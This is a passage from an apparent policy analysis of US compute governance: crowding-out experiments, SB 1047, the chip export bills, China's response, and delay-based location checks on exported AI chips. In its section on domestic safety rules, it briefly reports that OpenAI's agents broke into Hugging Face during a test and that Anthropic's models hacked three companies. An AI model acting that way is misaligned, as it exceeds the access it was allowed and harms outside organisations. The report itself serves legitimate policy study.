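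On this account, a measure could survive because the new president wanted it or because he had no power to remove it. This explanation was devised after the outcomes were known, and ten elements from one change of government are too few to test it properly. If it is right, a statute would do most to preserve the duties on domestic developers, which a new administration is least likely to keep by choice.

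### Evidence that would settle the question

Three of the five rules never applied to anyone: the cloud proposal, the quarterly reports and the Diffusion Rule. The H20 restriction held for about three months, and Biden's order produced one known survey. They show how easily one president can undo another's measures, but give little evidence of what several years of enforcement would have built. Nobody knows whether BIS would have learned to spot a false report, because it never received reports regularly.

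Congress or the Commerce Department's inspector general could supply some of the missing evidence by finding out whether BIS kept the 2024 survey, whether anyone has consulted it since, and where the staff who ran it now work. If officials used the survey to draft a later rule, the executive order left behind more than a numerical threshold. If they have lost track of it, the case for lasting administrative benefits looks weak even for the only one of the five rules that produced any reports from developers.

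The state laws and the November rule will provide further evidence. California and New York officials may start asking developers for their compute calculations, or they may accept a company's word about whether a model is above the threshold. BIS could compare the new monthly reports with the chips present in a sample of Malaysian data centres. A high error rate would show early on that collecting declarations is not enough, though a low one would not prove that the method works against a government that wants to cheat. The foundry rule has the longest record of the January 2025 measures, and its quarterly reports can already be compared with the foundries' own production data.

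## Whether early rules weakened support for later ones

An agency can keep its forms, staff and definitions while politicians lose interest in using them. Early compute rules may have reduced support for later ones in three ways. Voters and legislators may have concluded that somebody was already dealing with the problem. Companies that fought the first rules may have stayed organised to fight the next. Foreign governments may have responded to one-sided American controls by building AI industries that outsiders find harder to inspect. Climate researchers have run randomised experiments on the first effect, complacency. The only evidence on the other two is a short political record in which many things happened at once.

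### Experiments on complacency

In 2019, three behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published the most direct test of complacency, a set of six survey experiments. They paired a carbon tax of $40 a ton with a weaker climate measure, a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could only adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the last three, some decided whether to adopt the nudge before deciding on the tax, and others decided in the opposite order. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the nudge had no effect.

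| Comparison | People | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge added to the options | 201 | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% | 0.07 |
| Repeat, stressing what the tax costs households | 399 | 46% | 38% | 0.11 |
| Second repeat, stressing the cost | 402 | 45% | 26% | below 0.001 |
| Same, but with a nudge towards retirement saving | 400 | 44% | 44% | 0.91 |
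| Nudge decided before the tax | 409 | 61% | 43% | below 0.001 |
| Same, among graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| Nudge decided before the tax, repeat | 379 | 70% | 60% | 0.06 |

Support for the carbon tax was lower in all seven comparisons with a green nudge, although chance could plausibly explain three of the differences taken singly. The pooled effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which most social scientists would call small to moderate. The retirement nudge made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect was similar in pensions, where support for expanding Social Security fell from 59 to 41 per cent among people who had first decided on the retirement nudge.

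Participants tended to think the nudge would cut pollution about as much as the tax, or more, and at less cost to them. In the final experiment, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve. In that group, 72 per cent supported the tax, about the same share as among people who had decided on the tax first. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) found a related effect when people were reminded of their own energy saving rather than offered a weaker policy. In survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, the political scientist Seth Werfel asked some participants to list what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down. They were less likely than the other participants to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel argues that making the list led them to feel enough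 progress was under way.

*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. According to the research institute Landcare Research, this reading was more likely to lower support for climate policy than for biodiversity policy. As with the retirement nudge, the effect was strongest when the small measure and the larger policy addressed the same problem.

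Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. Harm occurred only under particular conditions, including that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews the evidence and advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Belfield presents a chip register in a similar way.

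### From survey participants to legislators

Compute rules put their costs on a few large companies, so the evidence in *Moderating spillover* suggests they would rarely make voters complacent. Most voters have no opinion about reporting thresholds anyway. Legislators and senior officials would decide whether to accept an inspection regime, and few experiments have studied people like them.

The study of public policy graduates comes closest to real policymaking. Of the 641 participants, 54 per cent had held a job in which they influenced policy, and the effect persisted when the researchers looked at that group alone. So expertise may offer little protection against it. But the participants answered hypothetical questions in a few minutes, with no lobbyist or party leader to consider.

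Green electricity plans and carbon taxes both cut emissions, so a household on a green plan can feel less need for the tax. Reporting rules and inspections, by contrast, do different jobs, since a report on a training run gives an inspector something to check. A legislator who understands this may see a reporting law as incomplete without inspections, while one who doesn't may think the law is enough.

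Politicians have argued that limited rules could breed complacency. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out large models and places lighter requirements on their developers. That suggests the concern was at most part of his reason for the veto.

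Events in Washington offer a rough test. After BIS issued its limits on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, members of Congress could have said that officials had acted. Instead, a week later, senior members of both parties were demanding chip legislation, according to *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). However, a scandal at Nvidia was dominating the news that month, so their reaction reveals little about how they would have behaved in a quiet one.

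Voluntary measures may be more likely to weaken support for later rules, because companies can offer them just when a mandatory version looks likely to pass. Leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that this could ease some of the concerns behind a bill that would make tracking compulsory. If a legislator dropped such a bill and cited Nvidia's promise as the reason, that would be a clear case of crowding out.

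Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on legislative staff. They would tell a random half about an existing reporting law, then ask everyone whether they would support inspections of data centres. If 60 per cent of the staff who weren't told supported inspections, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point drop. That many busy people may be hard to recruit, but state legislatures and Congress together employ many thousands. Researchers could also tell a third group about the law and that nobody checks the reports. If the climate results carry over, the added information alone should remove most of the effect.

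### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047 resembled a verification regime more than Biden's executive order did. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over serious harm.

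OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate the safety of advanced models. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later backed Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leicht predicted that opponents of one bill would be ready for the next, and that seems right in this case, at least for the richest opponents.

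The same companies and investors also supported a federal override of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, and failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

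*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to federal regulators and undergo outside audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In 2025 the opponents of state laws sought a longer override and offered no comparable federal duties. If Congress passed the draft, their campaign would have helped to produce audits twice as frequent as those in SB 1047. But Congress could also weaken the duties and keep the override. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups have criticised the draft.

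California's experience suggests a real loss for verification. SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold but dropped its compulsory audits and customer checks, which would have let people outside a company examine its conduct. The sponsors had learned from the veto what the governor would sign. Still, the state had a law within a year of the veto, so the fight over SB 1047 did not prevent later legislation.

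It is harder to show that SB 1047 created this opposition. State legislators had introduced hundreds of other AI bills, most of them unrelated to compute, and a technology investor would have disliked many of them. Andreessen Horowitz would probably have spent money on AI politics whatever California did. The bill may have affected the timing, and some of the campaign's members certainly met because of it.

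### Congress and the chip bills

While developers and state legislators argued about safety laws, support grew in Congress for bills on chips. These bills come from concern about China, and several would create tools that a verifier could use.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Requires licences for advanced chips and lets Congress block sales to China | Passed a House committee 42 to 2; in the Senate's draft defence bill |
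| Chip Security Act | Requires chipmakers to track where advanced chips are | Passed the same House committee 42 to 0; in the Senate's draft defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate in May |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department regulate rented computing power | One of the bills that lawmakers want to add to the defence bill |

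The first of these votes took place early in the year, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Sacks endorsed a post that said the bill would limit the president's freedom to act and linked it to former Obama and Biden staff. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, only two Republicans voted against the bill. A third, Darrell Issa, voted "present", objecting that "Congress is not a good regulator". The bill's Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, said he wanted Congress to treat advanced chips much as it treats arms sales.

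The whistleblower bill had an easier passage. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* sets out its terms. Someone whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fine. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure place to submit reports, and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for reporting. An inspectorate for AI agreements would benefit from a very similar scheme, though its informants would report hidden training runs rather than resold servers.

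Industry groups fought the tracking bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a 3 September letter from groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. The groups argued that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology would do harm. That same month, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory federal rules on AI safety. A developer can evidently support tests of its models while its trade association opposes checks on chips, and the association's opposition matters more for planning a verification regime.

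Some of the opposition was tactical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this.

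This support had not yet produced a law on licences or tracking. The Senate's defence bill stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the bill's funding level and to military action involving Iran. So for several months the main obstacle to the chip bills was unrelated to chips or to any earlier rule.

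### Why support grew

Much of the later coverage attributes support for new rules to a scandal. In November 2026, reports appeared of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US intelligence has linked her to China's state security service. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) cites lawmakers and advocates who thought the news made legislation more likely.

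But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's two votes and the Senate's passage of the whistleblower bill all came at least five months before the scandal. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) shows that the licensing bill was in the Senate's draft by mid-July. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) already described broad support in Congress for controls on AI exports in December 2025.

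The scandal weakened the main opponent, Nvidia. On 3 December 2025 Huang had met privately with Trump and a group of Republican senators. A provision that Nvidia opposed, which would have given American buyers priority for its chips, was dropped from that year's defence bill. Exactly a year later he faced the Senate Banking Committee in public. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that most Republicans had stayed quiet when the White House allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. By November 2026 the Senate majority leader was saying that new limits were highly probable.

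The committee votes need a different explanation. Most likely, Congress was reacting to looser rules. The administration had abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and approved H200 sales that December, and several members cited those sales during the first committee vote. People often value a rule more once it is gone. If that happened here, the early controls built support for later ones, but only because a new president relaxed them.

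Smuggling also strengthened the case for new laws, and it is partly connected to the early rules. The chip controls of October 2022 made those shipments to China illegal, when they would otherwise have been ordinary exports. Investigators looked for them, and each case gave Congress a reason to want better checks. A supplier can stop selling to a customer that resists inspection, but it cannot force the customer to allow one. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports a small example from Huang's evidence, in which Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some Megaspeed staff did not want Nvidia's representatives to examine their systems.

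Domestic safety rules developed differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) lists two bills from that month. One would set up a framework for testing advanced models before release, and the other would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. Senator Mark Warner introduced the testing bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, so his staff must have been working on it already. Still, no compute rule helped cause or reveal the incidents, so the attention they brought should be credited to the incidents and the companies that disclosed them.

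In June the administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. A bipartisan group of lawmakers questioned the legal basis for the controls, a technology company sued, and the Commerce Department withdrew them by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, policy experts warned that improvised measures could undermine American leadership in AI. Lawmakers still introduced two new bills in July, which suggests that a botched stopgap does not reliably weaken support for later rules. However, the incidents that July were serious enough that they could have hidden a fair amount of damage to that support.

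My best guess differs by subject, because a single verdict on "support for AI rules" would mix two different histories.

The early chip controls probably helped build support for later ones by making smuggling illegal and giving Congress something to defend. Support for domestic safety rules seems to have grown after the incidents, despite organised and well-funded opposition.

Better evidence would come from following the same companies from one bill to the next. If early rules harden opposition, the firms that Biden's reporting duty or SB 1047 would have covered should resist later audits and tracking more than similar firms that neither would have covered. Lobbying records and trade association letters would show whether they do. The midterm elections of November 2026 offer another comparison, between candidates whom industry groups spent money to defeat and similar candidates they left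 alone. For chips, the useful evidence will be how Congress votes after the scandal fades. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes an advocate of AI safety legislation who gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

### China's reaction to American controls

A regime that covers the United States and China needs both governments to trust its equipment. One-sided controls can damage that trust, because features that let an inspector locate a chip would also help a rival track it or switch it off.

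In July 2025, a proposed American rule gave Chinese officials a stated reason to be suspicious of Nvidia's H20 chip. American legislators had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, but Congress had not passed it, and no rule required tracking. At the end of July, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

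Chinese authorities may have had other reasons for the security warning. China was already trying to build up its own chip industry, and a security warning about a foreign product is a convenient way to steer buyers towards domestic ones. Later that year the authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips.

For a verifier, this shift matters more than the accusation. American officials can learn about an Nvidia chip from the foundry that made it, the exporter that shipped it and perhaps Nvidia's location software. They may have no such sources for a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. The more China relies on such chips, the less American officials can learn about Chinese AI from an American register, and the more a joint regime depends on declarations and inspections inside Chinese factories.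 Those would require China's agreement, which the United States didn't need to set up its existing checks.

Some of China's move towards domestic chips would have happened without the controls, since China set up a large state fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. Only the speed they added counts against the controls, and nobody has measured that well. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. Supporters cite testimony that the controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips. Both could be right, since Huawei can gain customers while its chips remain years behind.

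American controls can also annoy allies whose help a verification regime would need. The Match Act, also included in the Senate's draft defence bill, would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from supplying certain chipmaking tools to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own export controls to those companies. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML. A verification regime would need Dutch cooperation to track the locations of new chip factories, and the Dutch government may be slower to cooperate if its companies are threatened with American controls.

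### Controls as bargaining leverage

The reply is that without controls, China would have little to gain from accepting inspections. Belfield's plan depends on this incentive, since he wants to offer advanced chips to states that accept safeguards.

A simple model shows how the two arguments fit together. Let A be the value to China of regaining full access to American chips, R the value of having American developers inspected as well, and I the cost of being inspected. If domestic chips can replace a share s of what the American ones would provide, China gains from joining when:

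(1 − s)A + R > I

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 10, R is 4 and I is 12. Without controls, China already has the chips, so access offers it nothing new, and China stays out because R is smaller than I. With controls, it gains from joining as long as s is below 20 per cent. If fear of backdoors raises I to 13, that limit falls to 10 per cent. Controls can therefore make an agreement possible for a while and then make it less likely, as domestic chips improve and suspicion grows.

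Recent sales suggest that access to older American chips no longer provides much leverage in a negotiation. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Yet Nvidia said that licences for the H200 had attracted little interest, and sales of that chip in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Access to the newest chips probably still provides some leverage, because Chinese companies have rented them abroad and smugglers have found buyers for them.

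There has even been some bargaining over conditions. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department shared its proposed terms for H200 sales with the company early in 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter passed their position on to US officials. It is not clear whether the department adopted any of the changes they wanted. This is mildly encouraging for someone designing an agreement, because large Chinese companies discussed the terms on which they might have American chips. But they were acting as customers, and accepting a condition of sale is much easier than admitting a foreign inspector.

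Controls also give a government leverage only if it can relax them when it gets what it wants. The AI Overwatch Act would make that harder by letting Congress block sales. The Business Times describes the chip bills as turning export controls from a president's bargaining chip into law. So the advice to write rules into statute makes sense for reporting duties, but following it for export controls would reduce the government's leverage. Congress could preserve some of that leverage by writing into the law easier licensing for any country that accepts specified inspections. None of the chip bills' main provisions does this.

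Events in September 2026 showed how politically difficult such an exchange would be. President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In the same week, Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The dialogue is evidence against the strongest version of the foreign-reaction argument, since nearly four years of American chip controls had not made China unwilling to talk. It is weak evidence for anything beyond that willingness, because governments can talk for years without allowing access to data centres.

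What Chinese negotiators ask for will be more informative. If they offer some form of inspection in return for chips, the controls have created leverage. If they show no interest in chips but will discuss inspections on other grounds, the controls have become irrelevant to the bargain. If they refuse to consider any American-made device but are willing to use one built jointly, that would suggest the tracking proposals did lasting damage that engineers could work around. To judge the controls' effect on China's chip industry, researchers would need to compare its output with targets and forecasts from before October 2022, and check whether orders for domestic chips rose after each new American restriction or had already been rising at the same rate.

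## Whether chip tracking for export control can become verification of AI agreements

US officials want to know where exported AI chips are so that they can stop smugglers from taking them to China. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need much of the same information, so chip tracking is a current test of whether a stopgap can develop into verification. By December 2026, a tracking bill was before Congress, and Nvidia had started to require tracking software from some of its customers. Officials might build on these tools until they have a full record of who holds which chips, or Congress might accept a weak version and treat the problem as solved.

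### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is in the country or building where its owner says it is. Delay-based checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
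2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

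A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most (10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, that is good evidence that the chip is not in China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, where the border is only about 140 km away and the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling.

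A smuggler can easily slow a chip's reply, but a slow reply proves little because network congestion has the same effect. Speeding up a reply is more useful to a smuggler but harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre routes could make a chip seem closer than it is. This would mislead server operators who estimate distances from typical internet delays, but not those who use only the physical limit on signal speed, though that limit gives a much larger circle on the map. Smugglers could also take over a landmark, or extract a chip's key and use it in a device near the server.

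The check works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so the landmarks will not detect a shipment that disappears between the port and the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose registering every chip at a specific location, which would at least let officials notice if a chip never came online. Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the check for Nvidia's H100.

### Ten ways to check exported chips

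Delay-based checks are one of the ten near-term mechanisms that Avellar and Grunewald rate.

| Mechanism | What the checker does | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Traces sampled chips through sales and shipping records | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Visits the data centre and reads serial numbers | Established | High | Invasive |
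| Remote video inspections | Watches the site through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to show | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Asks owners to send in particular chips at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
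| Delay-based location checks | Times a chip's reply to a trusted server | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Investigates who owns and controls a buyer | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| KYC compliance audits | Confirms that exporters investigated their buyers properly | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | Compares a customer's declared use with its actual business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
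| Compute provisioning audits | Adds up the computation a cloud company sold to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the pair's own judgements, not test results. The pair had in mind well-funded, state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers who supply forbidden customers. A government that wants to cheat on an AI agreement it has signed is a more difficult opponent, because it can keep inspectors out or order every company in the country to help with the deception. Some of the high ratings would probably be lower against such a government. Even smugglers may be able to fool a site visit, as the alleged deception of inspectors in the Super Micro case suggests.

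Export documents get a low rating partly because companies sell some chips through chains of resellers, and paper records are least reliable in the later sales, where smuggling is most likely. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. A seller is responsible for a later diversion only if it knew of the plan or ignored warning signs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times.

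Random return requests would avoid this problem by testing whether the owner still has the chip. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or trade office. If 10 per cent of the chips had gone missing, a request for 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need to request about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance.

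Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in a fleet of 1,056. That seems right if BIS draws its sample from a whole country. But a site with 10,000 chips would replace only about 45 a year at that rate, so a request for 300 would be a real burden. The deadline also leaves time to fly diverted chips back, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours.

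Compute provisioning audits come closest to what an AI agreement would need, and they are the only one of the ten mechanisms that measures computation. Cloud companies would calculate the FLOP each customer used and report the totals twice a year. Since a customer could spread its work over several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

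Cost may determine which checks governments adopt. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that using signals from the chips costs less than the alternatives in the tracking bill, which include site inspections and sworn statements by companies. The news site Infobae reports this finding, citing *MIT Technology Review*.

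Signals are probably cheaper than inspections because a landmark network costs about the same however many chips use it, while inspectors cost more with every extra site. At $12.5 million a year, the top of the range that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the network would cost $125 per chip for 100,000 chips and $12.50 per chip for a million. It is less obvious why signals would be cheaper than sworn statements, unless CSET included the work a company must do before it can honestly sign one.

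### How Congress loosened the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the March text at length.

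| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of more advanced mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requirement to use the advanced mechanisms | Mandatory if the Commerce Secretary finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

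If Congress enacted the March version in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and advanced ones as late as December 2030, though the department could act sooner.

The March text also seems to allow a wider choice of methods. Avellar and Grunewald quote a version, apparently the original, that requires "mechanisms that implement location verification". The March text requires a mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman counts about four kinds of mechanism that would qualify, and the department could satisfy the law by choosing one. If it chose sworn statements, the law would produce more paperwork but almost no independent evidence.

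Site audits could also be weak, because the text calls for "periodic" ones. Rehman points out that smugglers can prepare for visits they expect, so inspectors need to arrive at random times or with very little notice. The department could choose to do this, but the quoted wording doesn't require it.

The provision on record-keeping matters more for a future agreement. The March text allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. A compulsory record would also help ordinary enforcement, since officials cannot tell that a chip is missing unless they know where it should be.

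Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. When the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, it called the requirements "new", "untested" and potentially infeasible. They were new, and nobody had tested delay-based checks on a large scale against determined smugglers. The claim that they might be infeasible is more doubtful. Newsroom America reports that, according to Representative Foster, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Nvidia later began to require location software from customers, which is better evidence that such tracking is feasible than Foster's memory of a conversation.

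Supporters hope to pass the bill as part of the NDAA. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. The Senate's version had stalled a week earlier. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America. Both chambers must agree on one text and pass it again, MeriTalk explains. In early December Congress was still considering the extra chip controls, so the final wording on registers, deadlines and methods was not settled.

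If the talks fail, the bill will expire with the current Congress in January, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Since both parties supported the bill in committee, the delay may matter more than the change of majority.

### Nvidia's move from optional to required tracking

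In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could use to monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling.

The company attached the first condition in early November 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol their chips to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferential access to its chips, so cloud companies have a good reason to accept. But by default, the software did not require them to share the location data with Nvidia or the US government.

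On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' chips.

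This is a significant change for Nvidia, whose trade association was questioning in March whether tracking could work at all. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to customers who ignore it. A customer that intends to resell its chips could leave them out of the system. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites, which would help if its staff compare what they find with its sales records.

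No rule ordered Nvidia to take these steps. The first condition came before BIS published its remote-access rule on 16 November, although the company may have known the rule was coming. Nvidia also faced a bill that would make tracking compulsory and criticism over smuggling. The building view is right to the extent that a visible gap in a stopgap rule helped bring about a requirement that could partly close it.

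The tool could also substitute for the law. In its announcement, Nvidia supported legislation to authorise the remote-access rule, but on smuggling it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration. A company policy is easier to change than a statute, and rival chipmakers do not have to follow it.

### What tracking would tell an inspector

A verification regime has to obtain declarations, check that they are true and complete, and respond when something is wrong. Chip tracking helps most with checking whether declared chips are where their owners say they are.

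Chip tracking can contribute to the declarations themselves only if somebody keeps a register of chips. Signals show where certain chips are, but officials also need to know which chips should be sending them. Fleet Intelligence leaves much of this information with customers, and the March text of the Chip Security Act leaves the register to the Commerce Department's discretion.

An inspector with a reliable count of chips can also estimate the largest training run their owner could have completed. At 60 per cent utilisation, 5,000 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, so the inspector could be fairly confident that nobody had completed a run of 10^26 FLOP at that site within the year, though the owner might have combined several sites. With 50,000 chips, the same run would take only 39 days. The inspector would then need to know what the chips were computing, which a location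 signal doesn't reveal, because a chip responds to the landmark in the same way whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

This gap already affects export enforcement, because US lawmakers worry about remote use of restricted chips as well as smuggling (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Location tracking may expose an intermediary who moves a chip to China, but it won't reveal that a Chinese company is renting a chip that stays in Malaysia.

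Undeclared chips are an even bigger problem. A tracking system cannot find chips that were never enrolled in it because they are too old, their owners keep them offline or a Chinese company made them. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret programme on its heavy reliance on inspecting facilities. An AI inspectorate would likewise need intelligence work to look for undeclared sites.

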